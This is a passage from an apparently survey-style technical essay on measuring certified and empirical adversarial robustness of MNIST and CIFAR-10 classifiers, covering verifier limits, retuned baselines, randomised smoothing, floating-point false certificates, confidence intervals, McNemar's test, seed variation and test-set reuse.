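On MNIST at 0.1, true robust accuracy must lie between 98.53% and 98.55%. The widest range, for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, is only 3.3 points. The number of undecided images may be smaller than the count in the third row, because branch-and-bound sometimes finds an error that AutoAttack missed, and that row would include such an image too.

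The verifier therefore accounts for little of the low certified accuracy at 8/255. A perfect verifier with unlimited time could add at most 85 images, or 0.85 points. The network misclassifies nearly half of the test set before any attack, and AutoAttack breaks another 17%. Only a better network could change those results. A better verifier could gain more at 2/255, probably because AD-CERT weights interval bounds at only 0.01 there, compared with 0.5 at 8/255.

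The count at 2/255 is also slightly uncertain. In a second table, Melis and colleagues give AD-CERT's certified accuracy as 65.20% instead of 65.08%, with the same clean accuracy, and do not explain the difference of 12 images. The time limit could be the cause, because they ran some of the harder verifications on faster processors, which would finish more proofs in the same time.

Different training methods tend to succeed and fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues compared six certified networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. None of the networks was provably robust on 5,206 of the images, and all six were provably robust on 2,268. If the networks had failed independently, these counts would have been about 766 and 18. Some images are evidently hard for every method of this kind, so two methods with similar scores have mostly certified the same images.

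### Retuned baselines

Researchers who introduce a new training method have much more reason to tune it carefully than to tune the older methods they compare it with. Verification is slow, so they often copy the older methods' results from earlier papers, which may have used a weaker verifier or a shorter time limit. To find out how much of the reported progress came from such differences, Mao and colleagues reimplemented the main methods in one program, corrected errors in how earlier code normalised values between layers, tuned every method and certified all the networks in the same way.

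Almost every method improved, and the oldest one caught up with its successors. The table compares IBP with the best of the newer methods that they tested (SABR, TAPS, MTL-IBP and a combination of the first two), counted in test images:

| Budget | Lead over IBP in the original papers | Lead after retuning |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 44 | 26 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 52 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 1,039 | 842 |
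| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47 | 13 |

On MNIST at 0.3, IBP left 8.15% more images uncertified than the best newer method according to the original papers' results, but only 2.48% more after retuning. Tuning explains nearly all of IBP's improvement. The new program certified 93.18% of images with the original settings, almost the same as the published 93.10%, and 93.80% with better settings.

The newer methods kept a large lead at 2/255. At 8/255, several years of work on ReLU networks had raised the number of certified images by 13 over a well-tuned IBP. The original papers had also reported the best of three training runs, whereas Mao and colleagues used one fixed random seed throughout. This makes their comparison fairer, but each result depends on a single run.

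AD-CERT's results need some of the same caution. Melis and colleagues built their method on Mao's program and compared it with Mao's retuned results, which are a much better baseline than those in older papers. But they used a different verifier, α,β-CROWN, and their own rerun of CC-Dist at 2/255 certified only 59.80% of images, while De Palma had published 64.60%. Their claim to improve on CC-Dist by up to 5.40 points relies on this rerun. It used the settings they had chosen for AD-CERT, and they acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap. AD-CERT's lead over the published figure is about half a point.

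### Randomised smoothing

The certificates described so far are deterministic, so if the arithmetic is right, the image is robust. Randomised smoothing gives a weaker, statistical guarantee, but it works with any classifier, however large. It adds random noise to the image many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. A small change to the image barely alters the distribution of noisy copies, so a class with a large majority must remain the most common answer.

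Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, set out the standard calculation. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class has probability at least $\underline{p}$, the answer cannot change within a straight-line (ℓ2) distance of

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Nobody can calculate the true probability for a neural network, so researchers estimate a lower limit from a sample, usually 10,000 to 100,000 noisy copies per image. Suppose a network labels 9,900 of 10,000 noisy copies "cat", with σ = 0.25. With 99.9% confidence, the true probability of "cat" is at least 98.65%, which gives a radius of about 0.55.

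The guarantee is probabilistic because there remains a chance of up to 0.1% that an unlucky sample makes the majority look larger than it is and produces a false certificate. Over a test set of 10,000 images, that allows up to ten false certificates on average. The guarantee also covers only the majority vote, so the underlying network may still be easy to fool on a single image.

De Palma notes that both randomised smoothing and Lipschitz bounds work best for ℓ2 budgets. The geometry of the ℓ∞ ball explains much of the difficulty with ℓ∞ budgets. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by ε moves it an ℓ2 distance of $\epsilon\sqrt{3072}$, which is 0.43 at ε = 2/255 and 1.74 at ε = 8/255. The radius of 0.55 in the example is therefore large enough for 2/255 but far too small for 8/255. Even if all of 100,000 noisy copies received the same label, the radius at σ = 0.25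 would be only about 0.95.

More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to classify. Mao and colleagues compared their deterministic results with a recent randomised smoothing method by Lyu and colleagues. The smoothing method's best certified accuracy at 2/255 was 51.98%, with σ = 0.5. At 8/255 it certified no images with σ = 0.25 and at most 14.57% with σ = 1.5, where clean accuracy fell to 39.86%. Deterministic methods clearly achieve higher certified accuracy for ℓ∞ budgets on CIFAR-10.

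### Floating-point arithmetic

A correct proof can fail to describe the network a computer runs, because most verifiers assume exact arithmetic. Computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds the result of every operation. If two class scores are almost equal, rounding can change which is higher.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether floating-point rounding in the network can produce a false certificate. He used a certifier that Tobler and colleagues had formally verified and that makes no rounding errors itself. It certifies an image if the correct class leads by more than the network's maximum rate of change multiplied by ε. Murray found pairs of almost identical images that the network classified differently, although the certifier had guaranteed that it would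 not. For ordinarily trained networks, however, this happened only at values of ε between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, which are far too small to matter. At the values of ε that Tobler and colleagues had used, his search found no false certificate for any test image.

The result changes if an attacker can choose the network's weights. Murray added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and subtracted the effect in the output layer. The two changes almost completely cancel in exact arithmetic. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, however, numbers near a million are spaced 0.0625 apart, so the computer stores 1,000,000.7 as 1,000,000.6875, and the subtraction does not restore the lost fraction. These rounding errors build up across the layer. The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of them, but Murray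 found misclassified inputs within the guaranteed distance for 24. He also refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%, for a CIFAR-10 network altered in the same way. These counts are minimums, because his search could have missed others.

All of these tests used ℓ2 budgets. Murray's MNIST budget of 0.3 limits the total distance, and an attacker who spread it evenly could change each pixel by only about 0.011. This is much smaller than an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, so his counts do not apply to the ℓ∞ results above. The rounding problem is still relevant to those results, since rounding has also produced false certificates from complete verifiers. Rounding errors are probably too small to noticeably change the certified accuracy of normally trained networks. They are a greater concern for someone who receives a network from an untrusted source, because a certifier that assumes exact arithmetic cannot distinguish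 Murray's sabotaged network from the original.

Murray's remedy is a certifier that calculates how far rounding could move the scores anywhere in the ball and certifies an image only if the correct class would still have the highest score. It rejected every certificate he had refuted. On most of his networks, the stricter test rejected few valid certificates. It rejected more on CIFAR-10, but he recovered most of them by running the network at higher precision beforehand and measuring its rounding errors directly.

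## How small a difference 10,000 images can detect

At a budget of 0.1, a verifier proved the AD-CERT network robust on 9,853 of the 10,000 MNIST test images. If the proofs are correct, the network is certain to be robust on those images. But most readers want to know how often it would be robust on new digits of the same kind, and 98.53% is only an estimate of that rate, because another 10,000 digits would have produced a slightly different figure.

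### The standard error

Suppose a verifier could certify the network on a share $p$ of all such images. Give each test image a score of 1 if the verifier certifies it and 0 if not, so that the average score is $p$. A score of 1 lies $1-p$ above the average and occurs with probability $p$. A score of 0 lies $p$ below it and occurs with probability $1-p$. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is therefore

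$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

The variances of independent scores add up, so the total over $n$ images has variance $np(1-p)$. Dividing the total by $n$ to get a share divides the variance by $n^2$. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured share and $p$:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

About 95% of samples give a share within 1.96 standard errors of $p$. The table shows this margin, in percentage points, for three accuracies close to the best certified results:

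| Test images | 65% (CIFAR-10, 2/255) | 94% (MNIST, 0.3) | 98.5% (MNIST, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | ±6.6 | ±3.3 | ±1.7 |
| 500 | ±4.2 | ±2.1 | ±1.1 |
| 1,000 | ±3.0 | ±1.5 | ±0.8 |
| 10,000 | ±0.9 | ±0.5 | ±0.2 |

The same formula works for clean accuracy and for accuracy under attack. An accuracy of 35% has the same margin as one of 65%, so the first column also applies to certified accuracy at 8/255. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of $n$, so halving it requires four times as many images. Measuring an accuracy of 65% to within 0.1 points would require about 874,000 images.

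The formula assumes that the images are independent and that nobody used them to choose the model. It slightly overstates the sampling error for CIFAR-10, because the test set contains exactly 1,000 images of each class, so the proportion of hard classes such as cats or easy ones such as ships cannot vary by chance.

### Very small samples

The ± margin is unreliable when a sample contains only a few failures or only a few successes. If a verifier certifies 197 of 200 images, the formula gives 98.5% ± 1.7, which extends above 100%. This happens because the formula calculates the standard error from the measured share $\hat p$, although the error depends on the true share $p$.

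The Wilson interval corrects this by including every value of $p$ that satisfies

$$|\hat p - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 197 of 200, the Wilson interval runs from 95.7% to 99.5%. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a normal approximation. It excludes a value of $p$ only if a count at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, would have a probability below 2.5%. It is a little wider as a result, from 95.7% to 99.7%. On a full test set, the choice of interval hardly matters. For AD-CERT's 9,853 images, the simple formula gives 98.29% to 98.77% and Wilson's gives 98.27% to 98.75%.

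The choice matters a great deal for the adversarially trained networks whose certified accuracy Mao and colleagues list as "≈0" because the verifier certified none of the first ten test images. With $\hat p = 0$ the simple formula gives a margin of zero, as if ten images had settled the matter. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit is the value of $p$ at which ten failures in a row would have a probability of 2.5%:

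$$(1-p)^{10} = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.31$$

Ten failures out of ten are therefore compatible with a certified accuracy as high as 31% (28% by Wilson's method). Melis and colleagues also report "≈0" for their teacher networks, on the same evidence.

Mao's team had a practical reason to stop at ten. One of these networks keeps its label on 7,241 CIFAR-10 images under AutoAttack at 2/255, and spending the full 1,000 seconds trying to certify each one would take 84 days on one machine. But testing 368 randomly chosen images would have taken at most a little over four days, and if the verifier had failed on all of them, the upper limit would have dropped below 1%.

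### The same networks on 200, 500 and 10,000 images

*Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) shows directly how a small sample affects a comparison, which few papers do. Its method, a form of randomised smoothing, uses one noisy copy of the image to estimate which pixels matter, dims the others, and then adds noise again before classifying.

Certifying one CIFAR-10 image this way takes about 26 seconds on a fast graphics processor, so the full test set takes three days per network. Lyu's team trained 18 networks with their method, three at each of six noise levels, and used 200 test images for their main results. On one processor, certifying all 18 networks takes 26 hours with 200 images and would take 54 days with the full test set. They also point out that the code Cohen and colleagues released with the standard smoothing method runs on 500 test images, although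 Cohen's paper describes using the full set.

In an appendix, Lyu's team tested some of their networks on all three sample sizes. The table shows accuracy on unaltered images for their method and for standard smoothing with better training settings. Each figure averages three training runs, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

| Noise σ | Test images | Standard smoothing, tuned | Lyu and colleagues' method |
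|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 200 | 79.0% (0.7) | 78.5% (0.7) |
| 0.12 | 500 | 82.1% (0.4) | 82.3% (1.1) |
| 0.12 | 10,000 | 82.7% (0.6) | 83.4% (0.5) |
| 0.25 | 200 | 70.6% (1.0) | 72.6% (0.9) |
| 0.25 | 500 | 75.6% (0.9) | 75.9% (0.9) |
| 0.25 | 10,000 | 77.2% (0.2) | 77.7% (0.1) |

The 200 images were harder than the test set as a whole, so every score on them is too low. The largest error is 6.6 points, for standard smoothing at σ = 0.25. The standard error for 200 images at that accuracy is about 3 points, so a random sample would be off by that much roughly one time in forty.

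The standard deviations in brackets measure how much the network varies when training is repeated, not how unrepresentative the images are. They are around 1 point or less on the 200 images because all three runs were tested on the same 200 and so shared the same sampling error.

The comparison between the methods also depends on the number of test images. At σ = 0.12, the new method trails by half a point (one image) on 200 images, but leads by 0.2 points on 500 and 0.7 points on 10,000. At σ = 0.25, it leads by 2.0 points on 200 images, 0.3 on 500 and 0.5 on 10,000. Even the 0.7-point lead at σ = 0.12 could come from differences between training runs.

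### The first images and the shared writers

When evaluating on the full test set is impractical, the easiest subset to choose is the first $n$ images in the file. On MNIST this biases the result, and a larger subset does not remove the bias, because the students' digits all come before the employees' digits, which are easier.

Suppose a network is provably robust on 97.5% of the students' digits and 99.5% of the employees', or 98.5% overall. The first 1,000 images would give about 97.5% ± 1.0, and the first 5,000 would give about 97.5% ± 0.4, a narrower interval that excludes the true 98.5%. Testing every tenth image takes the same amount of computation as testing the first 1,000 and covers both groups. A random selection works equally well if the researcher publishes the list so that others can use the same images.

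Shared writers cause a different problem, which affects the full MNIST test set as well. At most 298 people wrote the 10,000 digits. If one of them crosses their 7s in a way that confuses a network, many of their 7s may fail together, so the digits are not independent. Survey statisticians correct for such clusters by multiplying the variance by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of digits per writer and $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes for two digits by the same writer. The students wrote about 20 digits each and the employees about 104. If ρ were 0.05, the variance would roughly double for the students' digits and rise sixfold for the employees'. The 4,999 employees' digits would then be worth only about 810 independent ones.

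The correlation of 0.05 is an illustration, and the true value probably differs between networks. It can be measured because Yadav and Bottou matched digits to writer numbers. A researcher could also avoid the formula by repeatedly drawing random sets of writers, instead of images, and recording how much the accuracy varies. The ±0.2 points in the first table are the minimum margin of error when predicting performance on new people's handwriting.

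### Comparing two networks on the same images

When two networks are tested on the same images, detecting a difference between them takes fewer images than the margins above suggest. Only the discordant images, which exactly one network gets right, affect the difference.

Let $b$ be the number of images on which only the first network succeeds, and $c$ the number on which only the second does. The first network's lead is $b - c$ images. If the two were equally good, each discordant image would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss, and the lead would have a standard error of $\sqrt{b+c}$. McNemar's test divides the lead by this standard error:

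$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

By convention, a lead is statistically significant if $z$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which would happen about 5% of the time if the two networks were equally good.

A lead of more than 196 images is significant however many images are discordant, because at most 10,000 can be and 1.96 × √10,000 = 196. Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 record of 73.71% is 264 images above the previous 71.07%, and SortNet leads AD-CERT by 455 images at 8/255, so both leads are significant.

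If two equally robust networks have five discordant images, all five will favor the same network one time in sixteen, as often as five coin tosses all land the same way. A lead of fewer than six images can therefore never be significant at the 5% level. AD-CERT's MNIST leads are only one and three images, so the test set cannot distinguish them from no gain, though Melis and colleagues call the gains "modest but consistent".

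On only 200 images, a lead must exceed 28 images, or 14 points, to be significant regardless of how much the two methods' errors overlap. Lyu and colleagues' largest improvement was 15 points, which exceeds this threshold. On CIFAR-10 photographs placed on distracting 96×96-pixel backgrounds, their method classified 56.3% correctly at σ = 1.0, compared with 41.3% for the best alternative.

Most leads in certified training are between six and 196 images, and whether the test set can detect a lead of that size depends on the number of discordant images. Papers rarely report this number. Mao's team come close by counting how many of their six certified networks succeed on each MNIST test image. The expected counts are what we would see if the networks failed independently.

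| Networks that certify the image | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.1, observed | 93 | 25 | 21 | 30 | 32 | 56 | 9,743 |
| ε = 0.1, expected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 37 | 900 | 9,062 |
| ε = 0.3, observed | 452 | 73 | 53 | 51 | 80 | 111 | 9,180 |
| ε = 0.3, expected | 0 | 0 | 2 | 39 | 445 | 2,698 | 6,816 |

Mao and colleagues suggest training on images in order of difficulty because the networks fail on many of the same images, as they do on CIFAR-10. At ε = 0.1, all six networks succeed on 9,743 images and all six fail on 93, so any two of them can differ on at most the remaining 164.

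The largest gap at that budget is 31 images, between TAPS at 98.52% and CROWN-IBP at 98.21%. If all 164 images were discordant for this pair, $z$ would be 31/√164, or about 2.4. Equally good networks would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time, so the lead is significant even in the worst case. The published accuracies alone are not enough to establish this, because TAPS fails on 148 images and CROWN-IBP on 179, which would allow up to 327 discordant images and a $z$ as low as 1.7.

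At ε = 0.3 the largest gap is again 31 images, this time between TAPS and STAPS (a combination of SABR and TAPS). But the two networks could disagree on as many as 368 images, in which case $z$ would be only 1.6. The gap is significant only if they disagree on fewer than about 250 images.

The table also gives the average number of images on which two networks disagree. If $k$ of the six networks certify an image, $k(6-k)$ of the 15 possible pairs disagree on it. Summing over all images and dividing by 15 gives an average of 73 images per pair at ε = 0.1 and 163 at ε = 0.3. Independent networks with the same accuracies would disagree on about 320 and 1,160. Because the networks share so many failures, testing them on the same images is as informative as testing them on separate sets more than four times as large at 0.1 and seven times as large at 0.3.

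Mao's team published similar counts for CIFAR-10, which lead to these approximate thresholds:

| Budget | Average discordant images per pair | Lead needed with average disagreement | Lead needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 73 | 17 | 25 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 163 | 25 | 38 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 1,509 | 76 | 113 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1,120 | 66 | 99 |

By this standard, much of the progress since IBP is too small to detect. In Mao's retuned results, the best newer method's leads over IBP are significant at the smaller budgets (26 images on MNIST and 842 on CIFAR-10) but well below the thresholds at the larger budgets (15 images on MNIST and 13 on CIFAR-10). AD-CERT's leads over CC-Dist, the next best method, are 48 and 32 images on CIFAR-10, which are also too small unless the two methods disagree on unusually few images.

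These thresholds assume a single comparison chosen in advance. Comparing six methods takes 15 comparisons, and the largest of 15 gaps will often look significant by luck. The simplest correction divides the 5% level by 15. The 31-image gap at ε = 0.1 would then remain significant only if TAPS and CROWN-IBP disagreed on no more than about 111 images. That is likely, given the average of 73, but it can't be confirmed from the published table. The evidence is also weaker because test images share writers. If the two methods disagreed on 164 images, the worst case, a 55% increase in variance from this clustering would make even the uncorrected result insignificant.

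### Variation between training runs

McNemar's test compares two particular networks, whereas a paper about a training method usually makes a claim about the method. Training starts from random weights and processes the images in random order, so the same method produces a different network each time. Mao and colleagues trained each of their certified networks with three random seeds, the numbers that determine these random choices. The table gives the average certified accuracy and the standard deviation between runs, in per cent:

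| Method | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 98.25 ± 0.03 | 93.82 ± 0.10 | 55.32 ± 0.68 | 34.99 ± 0.28 |
| CROWN-IBP | 98.17 ± 0.05 | 93.84 ± 0.12 | 56.69 ± 0.58 | 32.49 ± 0.18 |
| SABR | 98.42 ± 0.03 | 93.64 ± 0.06 | 63.62 ± 0.22 | 34.97 ± 0.62 |
| TAPS | 98.50 ± 0.04 | 93.90 ± 0.11 | 61.37 ± 0.09 | 34.89 ± 0.40 |
| STAPS | 98.38 ± 0.10 | 93.60 ± 0.05 | 63.96 ± 0.27 | 35.32 ± 0.25 |
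| MTL-IBP | 98.31 ± 0.06 | 93.82 ± 0.21 | 64.00 ± 0.37 | 35.23 ± 0.18 |

On 10,000 images, a standard deviation of 0.1 points is ten images. The differences between runs are larger than many of the leads that researchers report. At 8/255, STAPS ranks fifth of the six methods in the main results, which use a single seed, but first when the results are averaged over three runs. Averaging also shrinks MTL-IBP's lead over STAPS at 2/255 from 20 images to 4.

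TAPS leads CROWN-IBP by 0.33 points on MNIST at 0.1, and it leads STAPS by 0.30 points at 0.3. Both gaps are several times the variation between runs, so luck in training is unlikely to explain either. But every run used the same 10,000 test digits, and at least at 0.3, TAPS could be ahead because those digits happen to suit it.

Three runs are also too few to measure the variation itself. If results follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could be anything from about half to six times the value calculated from three runs. Melis and colleagues trained MTL-IBP three times at 8/255 and found a standard deviation of 0.90 points, five times the 0.18 that Mao's team found for the same method and budget. They also report that AD-CERT varies less than the two methods they compared it with, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. But if two methods were equally variable, the standard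 deviations from three runs of each would still differ at least sixfold, as they do between AD-CERT and MTL-IBP, about 5% of the time.

In repeated runs, AD-CERT does keep its lead over Melis's own version of CC-Dist, averaging 35.78% against 34.68%, with little variation in either. Melis's team report no repeated runs for MNIST. The standard deviation for older methods on MNIST is 3 to 10 images at 0.1 and 5 to 21 at 0.3, so a second run of AD-CERT could easily reverse its leads of one and three images.

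The original papers on these methods reported only the best of three runs, which makes a method look better than it is, especially if its results vary widely between runs. The best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. For SABR at 8/255, this is about 52 images, four times the best newer method's lead over IBP at that budget.

Mao and colleagues compared their three-run averages with the original papers' figures and concluded that their improvements exceed three standard deviations in most cases. Their tables show improvements this large for 10 of the 24 combinations of method and budget on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and for none at 8/255, so "most" is not accurate for these two test sets. The comparison does put their results at a disadvantage, because it sets an average against a best run.

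### Random attacks

Empirical robust accuracy has another source of randomness, because PGD starts from a random point and Square Attack makes random changes. Suppose the test set contains 100 images on which each run of an attack has a 10% chance of making the network err. One run will succeed on about 10 of them, give or take 3, but at least one of twenty runs will succeed on about 88.

Averaging the accuracy over the twenty runs, as one should for training runs, would be a mistake because an error found in any run is a real error. The average would count about 90 of the 100 images as robust, when the runs together had shown that only about 12 might be.

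Using more test images does not correct for a weak attack either. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, show this with an attack that does not follow gradients. A ReLU network divides the space of images into regions and is linear within each one, so a program can efficiently find the nearest misclassified image inside a given region. Searching every region would give the exact answer, but there are far too many. The attack instead picks random points near the best adversarial image found so far and searches the regions that contain them, 400 or 500 in all.

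Croce and colleagues report that PGD and two other established attacks sometimes greatly overestimated robustness to ℓ2 changes, including for networks trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. Testing on a million images would not reduce such an overestimate. The ± margin around an empirical robust accuracy therefore describes only how well the test images represent other images under the same attack.

Randomised smoothing has a similar complication. Lyu and colleagues allow a 5% chance of error in the calculation for each image, which in principle permits up to 500 false certificates in a test set of 10,000. The real number should be far lower, because a certificate at a given budget can be false only if the image's true radius is smaller than that budget, and an unlucky sample is likely to overstate the radius only slightly. Still, readers need to know the permitted error as well as the 0.9-point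 sampling margin, because the permitted error is much larger.

### What a paper should report

For a single accuracy, a paper should give the number of successes, the number of test images, how the researchers chose them, and a Wilson or Clopper–Pearson interval. "0 of the first 10" is more informative than "≈0" and almost as short. A certified result also needs the verifier's time limit and the hardware.

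The most useful addition to a comparison is a list of the test images on which each network succeeded. This takes one bit per image, so the results for a full test set fit in 1,250 bytes. With two such lists, anyone can count the discordant images, run McNemar's test and check whether the failures come from a few writers. Without them, a later researcher must obtain the old network and verify it again to compare a new method with it properly, which can take three days at 2/255.

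A paper that makes claims about a new training method should report several runs of both that method and its closest competitor. It should list every result, because three numbers are easier to judge than their average and standard deviation. When verification takes too long to repeat on all 10,000 images, certifying several networks on the same random 1,000 can be a better use of the time than certifying one network on the full set. For attacks, the paper should state the number of random restarts and count an image as broken if any of them succeeds.

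## Reused test images, near-duplicates and wrong labels

A confidence interval around a test score accounts only for the random selection of test images. It is no wider if researchers chose the network by its score on those images, if the network trained on near-copies of them, or if some of their labels are wrong. A larger test set with the same faults would give a narrower interval around a score that is still wrong.

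### Choosing among many models

Suppose a team trains 100 networks, each of which a verifier could certify on exactly 35% of new CIFAR-10 images. Their scores on the 10,000 test images will vary with a standard error of 0.48 percentage points. If the networks fail independently of each other, the best of the 100 will score about 2.5 standard errors above the average, or 36.2%. If the team publishes this score, it will overstate the network's certified accuracy on new images by about 1.2 points.

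A simple bound shows how this error grows with the number of models, $k$, and the number of test images, $n$. For one model fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality puts the probability that the measured accuracy is off by more than $t$ at no more than $2e^{-2nt^2}$. For $k$ models, the probability that at least one is off by that much is at most $k$ times as large. Setting this to 5% and solving for $t$ gives

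$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(40k)}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 images, $t$ is 1.4 points for one model, 2.3 points for a thousand and 3.0 points for a million. It grows slowly because $k$ appears only inside a logarithm. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) point out in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that the bound assumes researchers settle on all $k$ models before testing any of them. In practice, they design each model after seeing how the earlier ones scored. The resulting gap between test accuracy and accuracy on new images is called adaptive overfitting, and in the worst case it grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$, much faster than $t$.

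Reusing a test set can inflate measured accuracy even when the classifiers guess at random. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 such classifiers on a two-class problem with 10,000 test images. About half will score slightly below 50%, and the researcher reverses their answers. The classifiers now average about 50.4% on the test set. A majority vote of all 1,000 scores about 60% on it, but still gets only about 50% of new images right.

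Reusing a test set is much less risky with real classifiers because they tend to succeed and fail on the same images. If two models do so exactly, an easy test set raises both scores equally, and luck doesn't affect which one is chosen. Mania's team measured similarity as the share of images on which two models are both right or both wrong. It averaged 85% for 66 ImageNet classifiers, compared with the 62% that independent errors would give. On CIFAR-10, 20 networks from an automated search over architectures averaged 96.8% accuracy and 97.5% similarity, where independent errors would give about 93.8%. By the team's bound, this similarity lets researchers test about ten times as many networks with the same guarantee. The factor rises to 16,000 under the assumption, only roughly true, that the networks all succeed on a shared set of easy images and fail independently on the rest.

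Certified networks also tend to fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues' six networks have an average similarity of 89% at 8/255, compared with about 55% if they failed independently. If the 100 networks in the first example were this similar, the best would score about 0.6 points above the average instead of 1.2. The remaining chance variation would raise or lower all 100 scores together.

For the same reason, reusing a test set undermines rankings less than scores. Yadav and Bottou give the example of two classifiers that make 200 and 170 errors on 10,000 images, with 40 errors unique to the first and 10 unique to the second. The second is still significantly better in a paired test corrected for 4,545 comparisons. But a correction for only 50 experiments widens the interval for the first classifier's error rate to between 1.5% and 2.5%, which includes the second's 1.7%.

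### Choosing a checkpoint on the test set

Adversarial training makes it particularly tempting to use test images to choose when to stop training. Ordinary networks usually improve or hold steady as they train longer, but Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that adversarially trained networks can get worse. They repeated Mądry's CIFAR-10 training and measured robust error, the share of test images that the network got wrong under a ten-step PGD attack at 8/255. Robust error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling.

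A researcher can therefore gain eight points by reporting an earlier checkpoint (a copy of the network saved during training). TRADES, a method that balances clean and robust error, was known for a robust error of 43.4%. Rice and colleagues found that this result relied on choosing the checkpoint that did best on the test set. In their reproduction, the best TRADES checkpoint had a robust error of 44.1% and the final one 50.6%. Plain PGD training, with its checkpoint chosen the same way, reached 43.2%, so the apparent advantage of TRADES came mostly from when training was stopped.

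Most of the eight points are real, because the network gets worse on new images as it overfits. Luck adds a smaller amount. If ten checkpoints near the minimum were equally good and each pair disagreed on 1,000 images, the highest score would beat the average by about 0.3 points, which is larger than many published leads. Choosing a checkpoint on the test set also gives an unfair advantage over a competitor who chose theirs properly.

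The remedy is to choose the checkpoint using images held out from the training set. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) describes this as the default, and reports that the choice of checkpoint matters much less with enough data. The best checkpoint came at about epoch 87 of 400 without generated images, but at the end of training with 20 million of them, when stopping early gained little. Checkpoint selection is therefore a bigger concern for older results, and for networks trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, than for the recent record holders.

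### New test images

*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) looked for adaptive overfitting directly, by testing old classifiers on images that nobody could have tuned them on. The researchers traced every CIFAR-10 image to its search term in the parent collection and took the 25 most common terms in each class, which cover more than 95% of the dataset. One researcher followed the original labelling instructions and picked about 9,000 unused images for those terms. A second reviewed them, as Krizhevsky's team had done. From the images that passed review, they drew about 2,000 with the same mix of search terms as CIFAR-10 and removed near-duplicates. They ran 30 published classifiers on the new images only after completing these steps.

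MNIST allows a cleaner test, because the 50,000 digits Yadav and Bottou recovered come from the same original test set of 60,000 as the official test images. Their reconstruction is also accurate enough not to affect the comparison. LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, misclassifies 0.82% of the official test images and 0.81% of the reconstructed versions of the same digits. The table gives clean accuracy for selected classifiers from both studies.

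| Test set | Classifier | Official test images | New test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Shake-Shake with Cutout (best of 30) | 97.1% | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 95.9% | 89.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 82.0% | 68.9% |
| MNIST | Ensemble of three networks | 99.76% | 99.68% |
| MNIST | VGG-11 | 99.63% | 99.47% |
| MNIST | ResNet-18 | 99.59% | 99.49% |
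| MNIST | LeNet-5 | 99.18% | 98.92% |
| MNIST | Nearest neighbours ($k$ = 3) | 97.05% | 96.81% |

Every score falls, but the ranking barely changes. On CIFAR-10, no classifier in the study moves more than four places out of 30. On MNIST, VGG-11 and ResNet-18 swap places, but their scores on the official test set differed by only four images.

The newest CIFAR-10 classifiers widened their lead over older ones on the new test images. The best network's lead over ResNet-110 doubled from about four percentage points to eight. Across all 30 classifiers, each extra point of accuracy on the old images went with about 1.6 extra points on the new ones, a figure that the team's follow-up, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), puts at 1.7. Adaptive overfitting should have had the opposite effect, since the designers of the newest classifiers had the longest record of test results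 to learn from.

Recht and colleagues then looked for other causes of the fall in accuracy. Sampling error accounts for little more than a percentage point, near-duplicates for at most one, and retuning a network's settings for 0.6. In the most informative check, they merged the official test images with four-fifths of the training images, retrained three networks on the mixture and tested them on the remaining fifth. The scores matched or slightly exceeded those on the official test set, which suggests that years of competition had not made the official images unusually easy for these networks.

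The remaining explanation is that the new photographs differ slightly from the old ones. Recht's team offered, only as an illustration, a simple model in which both sets contain easy and hard images and the new set has more hard ones. Under this model, every classifier's error rate would rise by the same factor. The measured factor ranges from 1.7 for AlexNet to about 3 for some of the better networks, so the model cannot be the full explanation.

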